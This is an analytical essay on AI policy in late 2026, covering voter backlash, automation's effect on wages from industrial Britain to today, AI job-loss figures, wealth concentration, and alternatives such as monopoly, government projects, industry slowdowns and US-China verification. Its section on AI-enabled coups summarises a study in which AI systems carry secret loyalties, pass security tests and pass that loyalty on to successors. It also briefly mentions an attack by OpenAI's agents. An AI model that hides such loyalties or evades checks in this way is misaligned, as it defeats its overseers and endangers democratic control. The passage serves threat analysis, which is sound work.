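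Two thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan, while NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict them.

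The election is good evidence that voters can make AI a political issue despite tens of millions of dollars of opposition. It is weaker evidence against Gilens and Page, because rich people and AI companies were on both sides, and ordinary voters have a better chance of deciding the outcome when the rich disagree with each other. The election would have been a harder test if the whole industry had opposed regulation.

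### From data centres to catastrophic risk

People can vote against a data centre without supporting safety testing. Those who live nearby notice the building, the noise and perhaps higher electricity bills. They can stop the project with one local decision, and they get the benefit themselves. A rule that lowers the chance of a catastrophe requires more than one town to act. It also costs money now, and if it works, nobody will see what it prevented.

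The exit poll also combined different worries. A voter who fears losing her job, a parent who distrusts chatbots and someone who expects human extinction could all say that AI will do more harm than good, but they would want different laws. Amodei thinks anger about data centres largely expresses wider economic anxieties. If he is right, a government could satisfy many of these voters with lower bills or better unemployment benefits, without regulating frontier models.

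Blocking data centres might slow AI a little if enough places did it, since every AI company needs computing power. But a project that one town refuses can usually move to another town or country, and a shortage of computing power would not make companies use more of it for safety.

So far, warnings have prompted more action on the most capable models than elections have. The June order followed the discovery of what Mythos could do, and the September accord followed the attack by OpenAI's agents. This is encouraging if serious warnings always come before a catastrophe. But both responses rely on voluntary commitments, which companies can abandon once concern fades.

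The new Congress may go further. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan wants to add audits and disclosure on recursive self-improvement to the FRONTIER Act, and that members of both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. But most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. Some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

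## Whether the gains from automation reach most people

Voters who fear for their jobs want to know whether wages will rise as AI produces more. Wages have usually followed productivity in the end, but in Britain, the first country to industrialise, this may have taken longer than a working lifetime.

### What automation does to wages

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a set of tasks, with people doing some and machines doing the others. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, which reduces the demand for workers (displacement). It also makes production cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Over time, new tasks may appear that people do better than machines (reinstatement).

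The average wage is output per worker multiplied by labour's share of output, so invented numbers can show how these effects add up.

| | Output per worker | Labour's share | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $100,000 | 60% | $60,000 |
| Machines take over some tasks, output rises 10% | $110,000 | 50% | $55,000 |
| The same, but output rises 20% | $120,000 | 50% | $60,000 |
| Output rises 10% and new tasks appear | $110,000 | 56% | $61,600 |

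In the second row, the economy grows by a tenth but the average wage falls by a twelfth. Wages are most at risk from machines that are only slightly better than people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies". If a worker costs $20 to do a task, a machine that costs $19 will replace him, as will one that costs $1, but the $19 machine saves far less money to spend on other people's work.

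Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced demand for labour in the United States by just under 0.5% a year by taking over workers' tasks, while the creation of new tasks for workers raised it by almost the same amount. Over the next 30 years, the annual loss from automation grew to about 0.7%, and the gain from new tasks fell to 0.35%.

### Britain's long wait

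Automation in the British cotton industry first helped workers and then hurt them, all within about 40 years. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. Cheap yarn created so much work for weavers, who still used handlooms, that many former spinners joined them. Then factories adopted power looms. Handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, and they had few other jobs to move to. There were about 240,000 of them in 1820, when factories employed only 11,000 weavers.

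Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared wages with output for the whole country.

| | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |
| Whole period | +177% | +150% |

By 1900, wages had made up most of the lost ground, but nobody who started work in 1780 lived to benefit.

Allen explains both periods by the supply of capital. The new technology needed factories, machines and housing for workers in growing towns, and extra labour could do little to replace them. Capital was scarce, so its owners earned high profits. They reinvested part of these profits, while workers saved almost nothing. In his account, this inequality funded the investment that eventually raised wages. By the middle of the century, there was enough capital to match the technology, and wages began to grow with productivity.

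Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, doubts that profits grew at workers' expense. He corrects Allen's estimate of growth in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 from 46% to 39%. He also notes that other researchers put wage growth over the same period as high as 35% and 47%, which would nearly eliminate the gap between output and wages. One of these estimates comes from *Unreal wages?*, which uses the pay of people hired by the year because nobody knows how many days a year day-labourers worked. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the higher estimates, but he disagrees with Allen's conclusion even when he uses Allen's figures for money wages.

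Between 1770 and 1840, output per British worker rose by 44%, while what workers could buy with their wages rose by 27%. But the prices of British products, especially exports such as cotton cloth, fell relative to the prices of what workers bought. Measured against the prices of British products, wages rose by 40%. Labour's share of national income therefore hardly changed, from 61% in 1770 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen thought it had fallen to 44% by 1860. Factory owners' profits rose a lot as a share of income, but a fall in landlords' share offset this. Similarly, if AI made software almost free but left housing and food expensive, workers could keep their share of income and still not live much better.

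Crafts argues that wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did, and because population growth roughly tripled. He estimates that if population growth had affected wages as it did in earlier times, it would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. *Considering the Counterfactual* (2021) also finds that population shocks were largely responsible for the slow wage growth.

The size of the national pause is therefore uncertain, though the weavers' losses are well established. If Crafts is right, steam and cotton did not raise productivity quickly before about 1830, so Britain is also a poor guide to what happens when a technology does.

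### Unions, votes or productivity

Acemoglu and Johnson argued in *Power and Progress* (2023) that workers gain from new technology only when it creates new tasks for people instead of merely replacing them, and when workers have enough power to claim a share. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and the law kept workers from bargaining together. Later, railways and other industries created new kinds of work, unions grew, and more men got the vote. Loungani, who reviewed the book for the IMF, notes that it gives the same explanation for the shared growth after the Second World War.

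The critics give more of the credit to productivity and the supply of workers. City Journal, published by a free-market think tank, objects that workers mainly compete with one another, so unions cannot raise wages across the economy. The economist Paul Seabright, writing in the TLS (2023), points to medieval peasants, whose wages rose after the Black Death because labour was scarce and fell again as the population recovered. In Noahpinion's *Book review*, Noah Smith adds that China and Bangladesh industrialised with descendants of the same textile machines while their wages soared. China did so without free elections or independent unions. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because many Chinese garment workers had left poorly paid farm work, while the British weavers lost a good trade.

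The timing in Britain supports the critics. Real wages were already growing by about 1% a year between 1830 and 1860, slightly faster than output per worker. Most working men did not get the vote until 1867 or 1884, and unions were not legally secure until the 1870s, so votes and unions cannot have started the rise in wages. They may have helped wages outpace productivity between 1860 and 1900, although cheap American grain also raised living standards after 1870.

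Acemoglu and Johnson's most original proposal is to steer invention towards tools that help workers. Seabright replies that almost every technology helps some workers and replaces others, and that it is hard to predict which. Someone who had tried to protect textile workers in 1780 might have opposed the spinning machines that were about to make weavers prosperous. A government could more easily stop favouring automation, for instance by taxing wages and equipment at similar rates, because that doesn't require predicting the effects of particular inventions.

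### American wages since 1980

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2022 that automation explained between 50% and 70% of the changes in the American wage structure over the previous four decades. They divided workers into 500 groups by age, sex, education, race and birthplace, and looked at how many of each group's tasks machines had taken over. The groups that lost the most tasks had the worst wage growth. They estimated that automation had lowered real wages by 8.8% for men who had not finished high school.

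This is good evidence that automation increased inequality, but the 50–70% figure compares groups with one another, so it doesn't show that automation made the average worker poorer. The kind of technology also seems to matter. According to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), Acemoglu and Restrepo found in other work that each additional industrial robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42%. Smith notes that in the same research, investment in information technology in general had either no effect or a positive effect on jobs and wages. AI's effects could resemble those of either.

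New tasks have been important in the long run. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate that 60% of Americans in 2018 worked under job titles that did not exist in 1940. It also suggests that these jobs appear long after a new technology does. Titles added during the previous decade accounted for 3.8% of work in 1990 and 11.4% in 2000, more than 20 years after the first popular personal computers. But a different method of identifying new titles gives 8.2% for 1990 and 4.4% for 2000, so the delay is not well established.

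### Jobs in late 2026

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment in the United States. The most widely quoted figures come from official statistics and from an AI tracker that the bank Goldman Sachs published on 1 December. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports both.

| Measure | Latest figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4% in November | People who took a worse job or stopped looking |
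| Change in payrolls | 6,000 fewer jobs in November | Why the jobs disappeared |
| Businesses that use AI | 25% | How much they use it |
| Layoffs that employers attributed to AI | 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026 | Hiring freezes and vacancies that never opened |
| Data-centre construction jobs above trend | 319,000 since 2022 | How long the jobs will last |

The layoff and construction figures cover different periods and measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that AI has created a net 111,000 jobs. The layoff figure adds up announcements, some of which companies may never carry out. A company may also blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since this sounds better to investors than weak sales. The construction figure is an estimate of how far employment exceeds its usual trend, and UA.News' *Goldman Sachs ocenił, że zatrudnienie przy centrach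 danych przekroczyło trend* (2026) points out that such work ends when the buildings are finished. The construction jobs also go to different people than the ones laid off, since a graphic designer in New York can't easily become an electrician in Texas.

The announcements also vary widely from month to month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. Goldman's total averages about 5,000 a month over the whole period, while American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in a typical month.

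Goldman has also tried to estimate the effects that companies don't announce. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that, by this estimate, AI removes about 25,000 jobs a month by replacing workers and adds 9,000 by making others more useful. The net loss of 16,000 a month would be roughly 0.1% of American jobs a year. The loss is small but falls heavily on people starting their careers. The unemployment gap between entry-level and experienced workers is 0.6 percentage points wider than before the pandemic.

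In a more encouraging OECD survey, employers that used AI were more than three times as likely to report adding staff as cutting it, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026). But AI may not have caused the hiring, since successful companies may be more likely both to hire and to buy AI. Their growth may also lead rivals to cut jobs, and the survey would not capture that link.

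Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9% of American workers, roughly 15 million people, over a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). That would be about 125,000 a month, five times the number of jobs Goldman estimates AI is replacing now. Most of these workers would probably find other jobs, but not always equally good ones. Goldman's research found that workers displaced by earlier technologies took about a month longer than others to find a job and lost more than 3% of their real earnings, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Layoff Warning* (2026).

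None of these figures can show whether most people will gain from AI. Wages can fall while unemployment stays low, as happened to the handloom weavers, most of whom kept working for less. But job figures also leave out the benefits people get as customers, and innovators have historically kept only a small share of the value they created. Better tests would be whether the typical worker's pay keeps up with output per worker, and whether young people who can't get a first job in one field find comparable work in another.

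### If machines could do nearly everything

How far labour's share of income falls depends a lot on whether new tasks keep appearing. In the model economy of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share settles at about 60% if new tasks balance automation and about 40% if there are none. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) assumes that new tasks arrive more slowly than AI improves, because people have to train for them and organisations have to change. If AI could also do the new tasks, creating them wouldn't help workers.

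Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider that case in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. The French economist Thomas Piketty had argued that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated unless something, such as war or taxation, prevents it. Most economists thought he was wrong about the past, because machines need workers. As capital accumulates, each extra machine earns less and workers become scarcer relative to machines, so wages rise. Allen thinks this happened in Victorian Britain. Trammell and Patel argue that robots able to do any job would remove this check, and wealth would then tend to concentrate as Piketty described.

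Suppose every person can do $50,000 worth of work a year, and so can every robot. If people were still willing to hire humans at that price, wages would stay at $50,000 as the number of robots grew, but labour's share of income would shrink towards zero.

| Robots per person | Labour's share | Income of someone who owns nothing | The same, with a 10% tax on robots' earnings shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
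| 1 | 50% | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| 9 | 10% | $50,000 | $95,000 |
| 99 | 1% | $50,000 | $545,000 |

Even a low tax would eventually make everybody rich if governments could collect it, but it would not make them equal. A family that reinvests all of a 10% return multiplies its wealth about 17-fold in 30 years, while a family that spends half the return multiplies it only about fourfold. Trammell and Patel add that the best investments are increasingly in private companies that ordinary savers can't buy into. Anthropic's listing in November opened one such company to them, but only after its early investors had made enormous gains. Trammell and Patel conclude that preventing extreme inequality would require steeply progressive taxes on capital, coordinated between countries to stop owners from moving their capital abroad.

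The table is too optimistic if robots get cheaper to build and run. A robot that could do a person's work for $5,000 a year would push wages down to about that level in any job where customers didn't care whether a person or a robot did it. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz point out that land and natural resources would remain scarce. Robots would compete with people for them, so landowners could collect much of the gain while workers became poorer in absolute terms.

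Some critics doubt that human work would lose its value. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, replied to Trammell and Patel that people who care about human company and creations will keep paying for them, creating new jobs. This is plausible for musicians and nurses, but somebody has to pay them, as with Drago and Laine's teachers. If nearly all income came from capital, many workers would depend on what capital owners enjoyed.

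Other critics can point out that the premise is far from true of today's economy. By most estimates, capital and labour still work together more than they replace each other. On the scale used to measure this, wages' share of income falls as capital accumulates only when the value is above 1, and some of the estimates Allen cites for the United States are as low as 0.2 to 0.3. Trammell and Patel accept this about the past. The disagreement is about whether AI will change it, and measurements from before AI can't settle that.

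Korinek and Stiglitz show that when a government can redistribute at no cost, technology that replaces workers can make everyone better off. When it can't, workers may lose even as the economy grows. They suggest taxing gains that owners did little to produce, such as higher land values and monopoly profits, because these taxes do less to discourage useful activity than other taxes. Shortening patents would also spread the benefits of an invention sooner, though it would reduce the reward for inventing.

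Sharing ownership is an alternative to taxing income every year. Sam Altman proposed in 2021 that large American companies give a public fund 2.5% of their value each year in shares, and that landowners pay it 2.5% of the value of their land each year. All adults would receive payments from the fund. If it never sold its shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and about half after 27. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982, so the idea is practical on a small scale. However, investors would pay less for shares the government was going to dilute, and a fund that owned half of the largest companies would give whoever controlled it great power.

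Both approaches work best for people who live where the owners do. Most of the world's people don't live in the United States or China, where the leading AI companies are. A garment worker in Bangladesh who loses her job to a robot has no vote in California, and her own government can tax only what foreign companies earn or own within its jurisdiction. Boix worries about the end of growth based on cheap labour, which would come just as the profits of automation went to shareholders abroad. Even if the rich democracies shared their gains well, most people could still miss out unless those countries also shared with foreigners, or competition made AI cheap enough for poor countries to build their own industries with it.

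## Whether other arrangements would do better

Relying on competing companies and elected governments makes sense only if nothing else would do better. The table compares the alternatives on four criteria: how much they tempt developers to cut corners, how well mistakes are noticed and corrected, how much they concentrate power, and how soon people benefit. The ratings are rough judgements relative to the present arrangement in the United States, where several private companies compete under light regulation.

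| Arrangement | Temptation to cut corners | Noticing and correcting mistakes | Concentration of power | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant company | Lower while its lead is safe | Worse | Higher | Fewer users, higher prices |
| Government project | Depends on foreign rivals | Worse if secret | Much higher | Probably slower for civilians |
| Authoritarian direction | Similar, from targets and rivalry | Much worse | Highest | Hard to predict |
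| Companies agree to slow down | Lower while they keep to it | Little change | Somewhat higher | Slower |
| Legal limits on every company | Lower at home | Better if results are public | Somewhat higher | Somewhat slower |
| International agreement | Lowest if countries comply | Better with inspections | Depends on who inspects | Slower |

### One dominant company

A company without rivals does not have to race, which is why mergers make AI safer in some models. But a monopolist would still ignore most of the harm to outsiders, and it would charge more. Suppose an AI service costs 20 per customer to provide, and ten customers value it at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Competition would push the price down to about 20, and nine customers would buy. A monopolist would earn the most by charging 60 or 70, so only four or five would buy.

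A monopoly can be inventive and still hold back innovation by others. The Bell System ran most American telephone service for much of the twentieth century, and its laboratories invented the transistor. In 1956, an antitrust settlement forced Bell to license its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) that the settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation in other industries, but not in telephone equipment, where Bell could still shut out competitors. A single AI company could similarly hold back what others would build on its work.

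Having two or three companies would give customers some choice, but it takes only two to race.

### A government project

Some Americans, including a congressional commission in 2024, have called for a Manhattan Project for AI, modelled on the programme that built the atomic bomb. A government project would have no investors to satisfy and could keep its models under tight security. But governments have rivals too, and a project can continue at full speed after its rival has dropped out. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project as a result, but almost everyone else stayed.

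Britain's bomb programme also had no shareholders, but in the 1950s the government wanted a hydrogen bomb quickly, partly to regain nuclear cooperation with the United States. Engineers trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel containers at Windscale to get more output from the reactors, and this reduced the margin of safety. One reactor caught fire in October 1957 and burned for about three days. Researchers estimated in 2007 that the radiation may have caused about 240 cancers.

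The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full report of the official inquiry because he feared it would endanger the agreement with the Americans. The public got a milder summary and did not see the full report until 1988. A democracy can therefore hide a serious mistake for 30 years if it treats the subject as a military secret, and it would probably treat an AI project of this kind as one.

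### Authoritarian direction

An authoritarian government can impose a rule without winning a vote. China has required security reviews of many public generative AI services since August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act became law. But the same Chinese rules require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values", so the reviews protect the ruling party as well as the public.

The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 is the best-known evidence that people cut corners even without a profit motive. Because of a design flaw, inserting the control rods to shut down the reactor could cause a brief power surge. Soviet engineers had observed this effect in 1983, but the designers did not fix it, and the operators did not know how dangerous it was.

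Soviet managers had production targets instead of profits. In *The Legacy of Chernobyl* (1990), the biologist Zhores Medvedev wrote that the director of the Chernobyl plant certified the reactor as complete on the last day of 1983, although it had not passed a required safety test. If he had waited, thousands of people would have lost their bonuses for meeting that year's plan. The reactor exploded during a later attempt at the test.

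After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet authorities took about 36 hours to evacuate the nearest town. They announced the accident only on 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Many children in the region went on drinking milk that contained radioactive iodine, and thousands of them later developed thyroid cancer. The British government hid the causes of the Windscale fire, but it warned people about local milk and stopped its sale within days.

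The two accidents show that plan targets and military rivalry can replace profit as reasons to hurry. They also fit Sen's argument about famines, since the Soviet government had no opposition or free press to force it to warn people. But two accidents cannot show which system is generally safer, especially since Chernobyl released far more radiation.

### AI-enabled coups

Putting AI development in a few hands could lead to a coup as well as a secret accident. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research group Forethought, that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways AI could make this easier.

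- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. They would no longer need to persuade anyone to join the coup.
- The head of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to him. These systems could pass security tests and then build the same loyalty into their successors, until some of them controlled military equipment.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking and planning. They might not need much of the army, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

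A single project makes all of this more likely. No outside experts would have good enough AI to check its systems for secret loyalties, and the army and the government would depend on one supplier. The project's lead could also grow quickly. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that, once AI fully automates AI research, there is a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months. In that case, a project four months ahead of its rivals would have an enormous advantage.

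They recommend that governments avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

The paper gives good reasons to think that a coup would be easier with AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power. It does not estimate how likely a coup is, because it makes no claim about how many leaders would attempt one. Competition does not remove the danger, because the head of one of several leading companies could also build secret loyalties into the company's AI, but rivals with similar technology would have a better chance of finding them.

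### When companies agree to slow down

Several companies could check one another without racing if they agreed to slow down together, but American antitrust law may forbid such an agreement. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

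The plaintiffs say the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They point out that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported the essay on the day it appeared. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they also cite the July statement by employees of frontier companies as an early sign of coordination.

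The plaintiffs in the antitrust lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google object to private agreements among the companies. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation. They argue that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous," as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

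The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. A society of engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Court held that antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good, so an industry cannot defend itself by arguing otherwise. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited this case to argue that regulators may have no right to accept less competition in exchange for greater safety.

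The plaintiffs' case looks weaker on the facts. They have to prove an agreement, and publicly supporting a proposal may not amount to one. Anthropic and Google also kept releasing new models that autumn, so subscribers may struggle to show they lost anything. But American law lets successful plaintiffs collect three times their losses, so even a doubtful case could discourage companies from discussing a slowdown.

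Amodei had expected legal trouble and asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover some safety conversations. Mondaq collected the responses of current and former antitrust officials, who were mostly sceptical.

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way for the leading companies to keep out challengers.
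- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety coordination. He offered a meeting to any frontier company with a concern.
- Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said that existing laws already deal with dangerous products and contain no exemption for AI.
- Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said that companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that the law does not prohibit genuine collaboration on safety.

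Whether existing law is enough depends on what companies want to do together. They can probably tell one another about a newly discovered weakness in their models, a dangerous incident or a way to block hackers. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department said sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement about release dates, spending on training or the speed of progress is much closer to a cartel's agreement to produce less.

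Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that a slowdown depends on the more sensitive kind of information, and competitors who exchange it privately take a legal risk. A company can still publish its progress on its own, as OpenAI plans to do with its models' perplexity.

Antitrust officials have good reason to be suspicious of joint restraint, because companies can also agree to hold back improvements in safety. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A better example of cooperation is the institute that American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It inspects their plants and shares reports of what went wrong, and the companies did not have to agree on how much electricity to sell.

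The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance. The department can also tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts thought guidance would be useful and did not want Congress to create an exemption. But guidance binds only the agencies that issue it, so customers could still sue.

### Limits that bind every company

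Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limits itself. It would also be a more legitimate judge of how fast AI should develop. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he doesn't want the industry to police itself, and he notes that Amodei's company is winning the race.

Under a common rule, companies can still compete on price and quality, so customers keep more choice than under a monopoly or a government project. But the regulator would gain a power it could abuse.

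The main drawback is delay, though the history of drug licensing shows that delay can also prevent harm. In 1960, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug was already on sale in Europe, and it harmed more than 10,000 babies around the world but very few in the United States. But when the FDA approved timolol for heart-attack survivors in 1981, it estimated that the drug could save at least 7,000 lives a year. Critics replied that Europeans had been using similar drugs for years.

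Regulators may become too cautious because the public can see the victims of a drug that should have been blocked more easily than the people who died waiting for a good one. Excessive caution matters less in AI if the rules cover only the few most capable models and leave ordinary uses alone. A more serious problem is that AI regulators have no test as reliable as the clinical trials that drug regulators can demand. They might have to limit computing power or the speed of development instead, which would slow some harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

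### Would slowing down give China the lead?

American law can't slow companies in China. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump said in September that the race with China would have a winner and a loser and probably no second place. Whether a slowdown would be dangerous depends partly on how far ahead the United States is.

The gap in computing power is large. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

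The gap between the best models is much smaller. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer with 7% of its rival's computing power would be about 2.4 years behind, but the best Chinese models are only months behind. Comparing two sites is a crude way to compare two countries, and American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers. Chinese companies can also learn from published research, rent chips abroad, and train their models on the answers of American models, a method called distillation.

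A follower that learns from the leader will slow down when the leader does. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and halves its speed. If China continued at full speed, it would catch up in 16 months. If half of China's progress came from copying, and that half also slowed to half speed, it would take 32 months. An American slowdown would reduce the lead, but the United States would not necessarily lose it if the slowdown were short.

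Amodei wants to protect America's lead during a slowdown by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and by acting against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This would give American companies more time for safety research, but it also gives Chinese leaders a reason to see the proposal as an attempt to hold their country back. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state newspaper China Daily, which objected that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global."

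Open-weight models make it harder for one country to act alone. The Record reported in November 2026 that the Republican chairs of two House committees had warned about American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Their examples included Airbnb and DoorDash. If the United States limited only its own companies, users could switch to Chinese models once these were good enough. If those models were eight months behind, the limit would keep a dangerous ability from the public for only about eight months, unless China slowed down too.

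### What an agreement would have to verify

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with a round planned for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). But neither step limits anyone's AI. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports.

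Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* adds that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries had objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in December.

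A promise about military AI is hard to check because the same drone might fly with or without a human in charge, depending on its software. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had a similar weakness. It banned an entire class of weapons but did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme.

The nuclear test ban of 1963 was less ambitious but more successful. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left underground tests legal because they could not agree on inspections.

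An AI agreement could also begin with what each side can see. The largest data centres take up a lot of land, use as much electricity as a city and need huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few factories can make. Inspectors could count the chips and check whether a data centre was training a new model or serving customers. They would need a way to do this without learning company secrets, and each government would have to let them into sites of great military value.

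Such limits would also have to become stricter over time. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, after three years a country could train an equally capable model with one 27th of the computing power, in a much smaller data centre that would be easier to hide. Inspectors would then need to track chips from the factory and watch for research that makes training more efficient, which satellites may be unable to detect.
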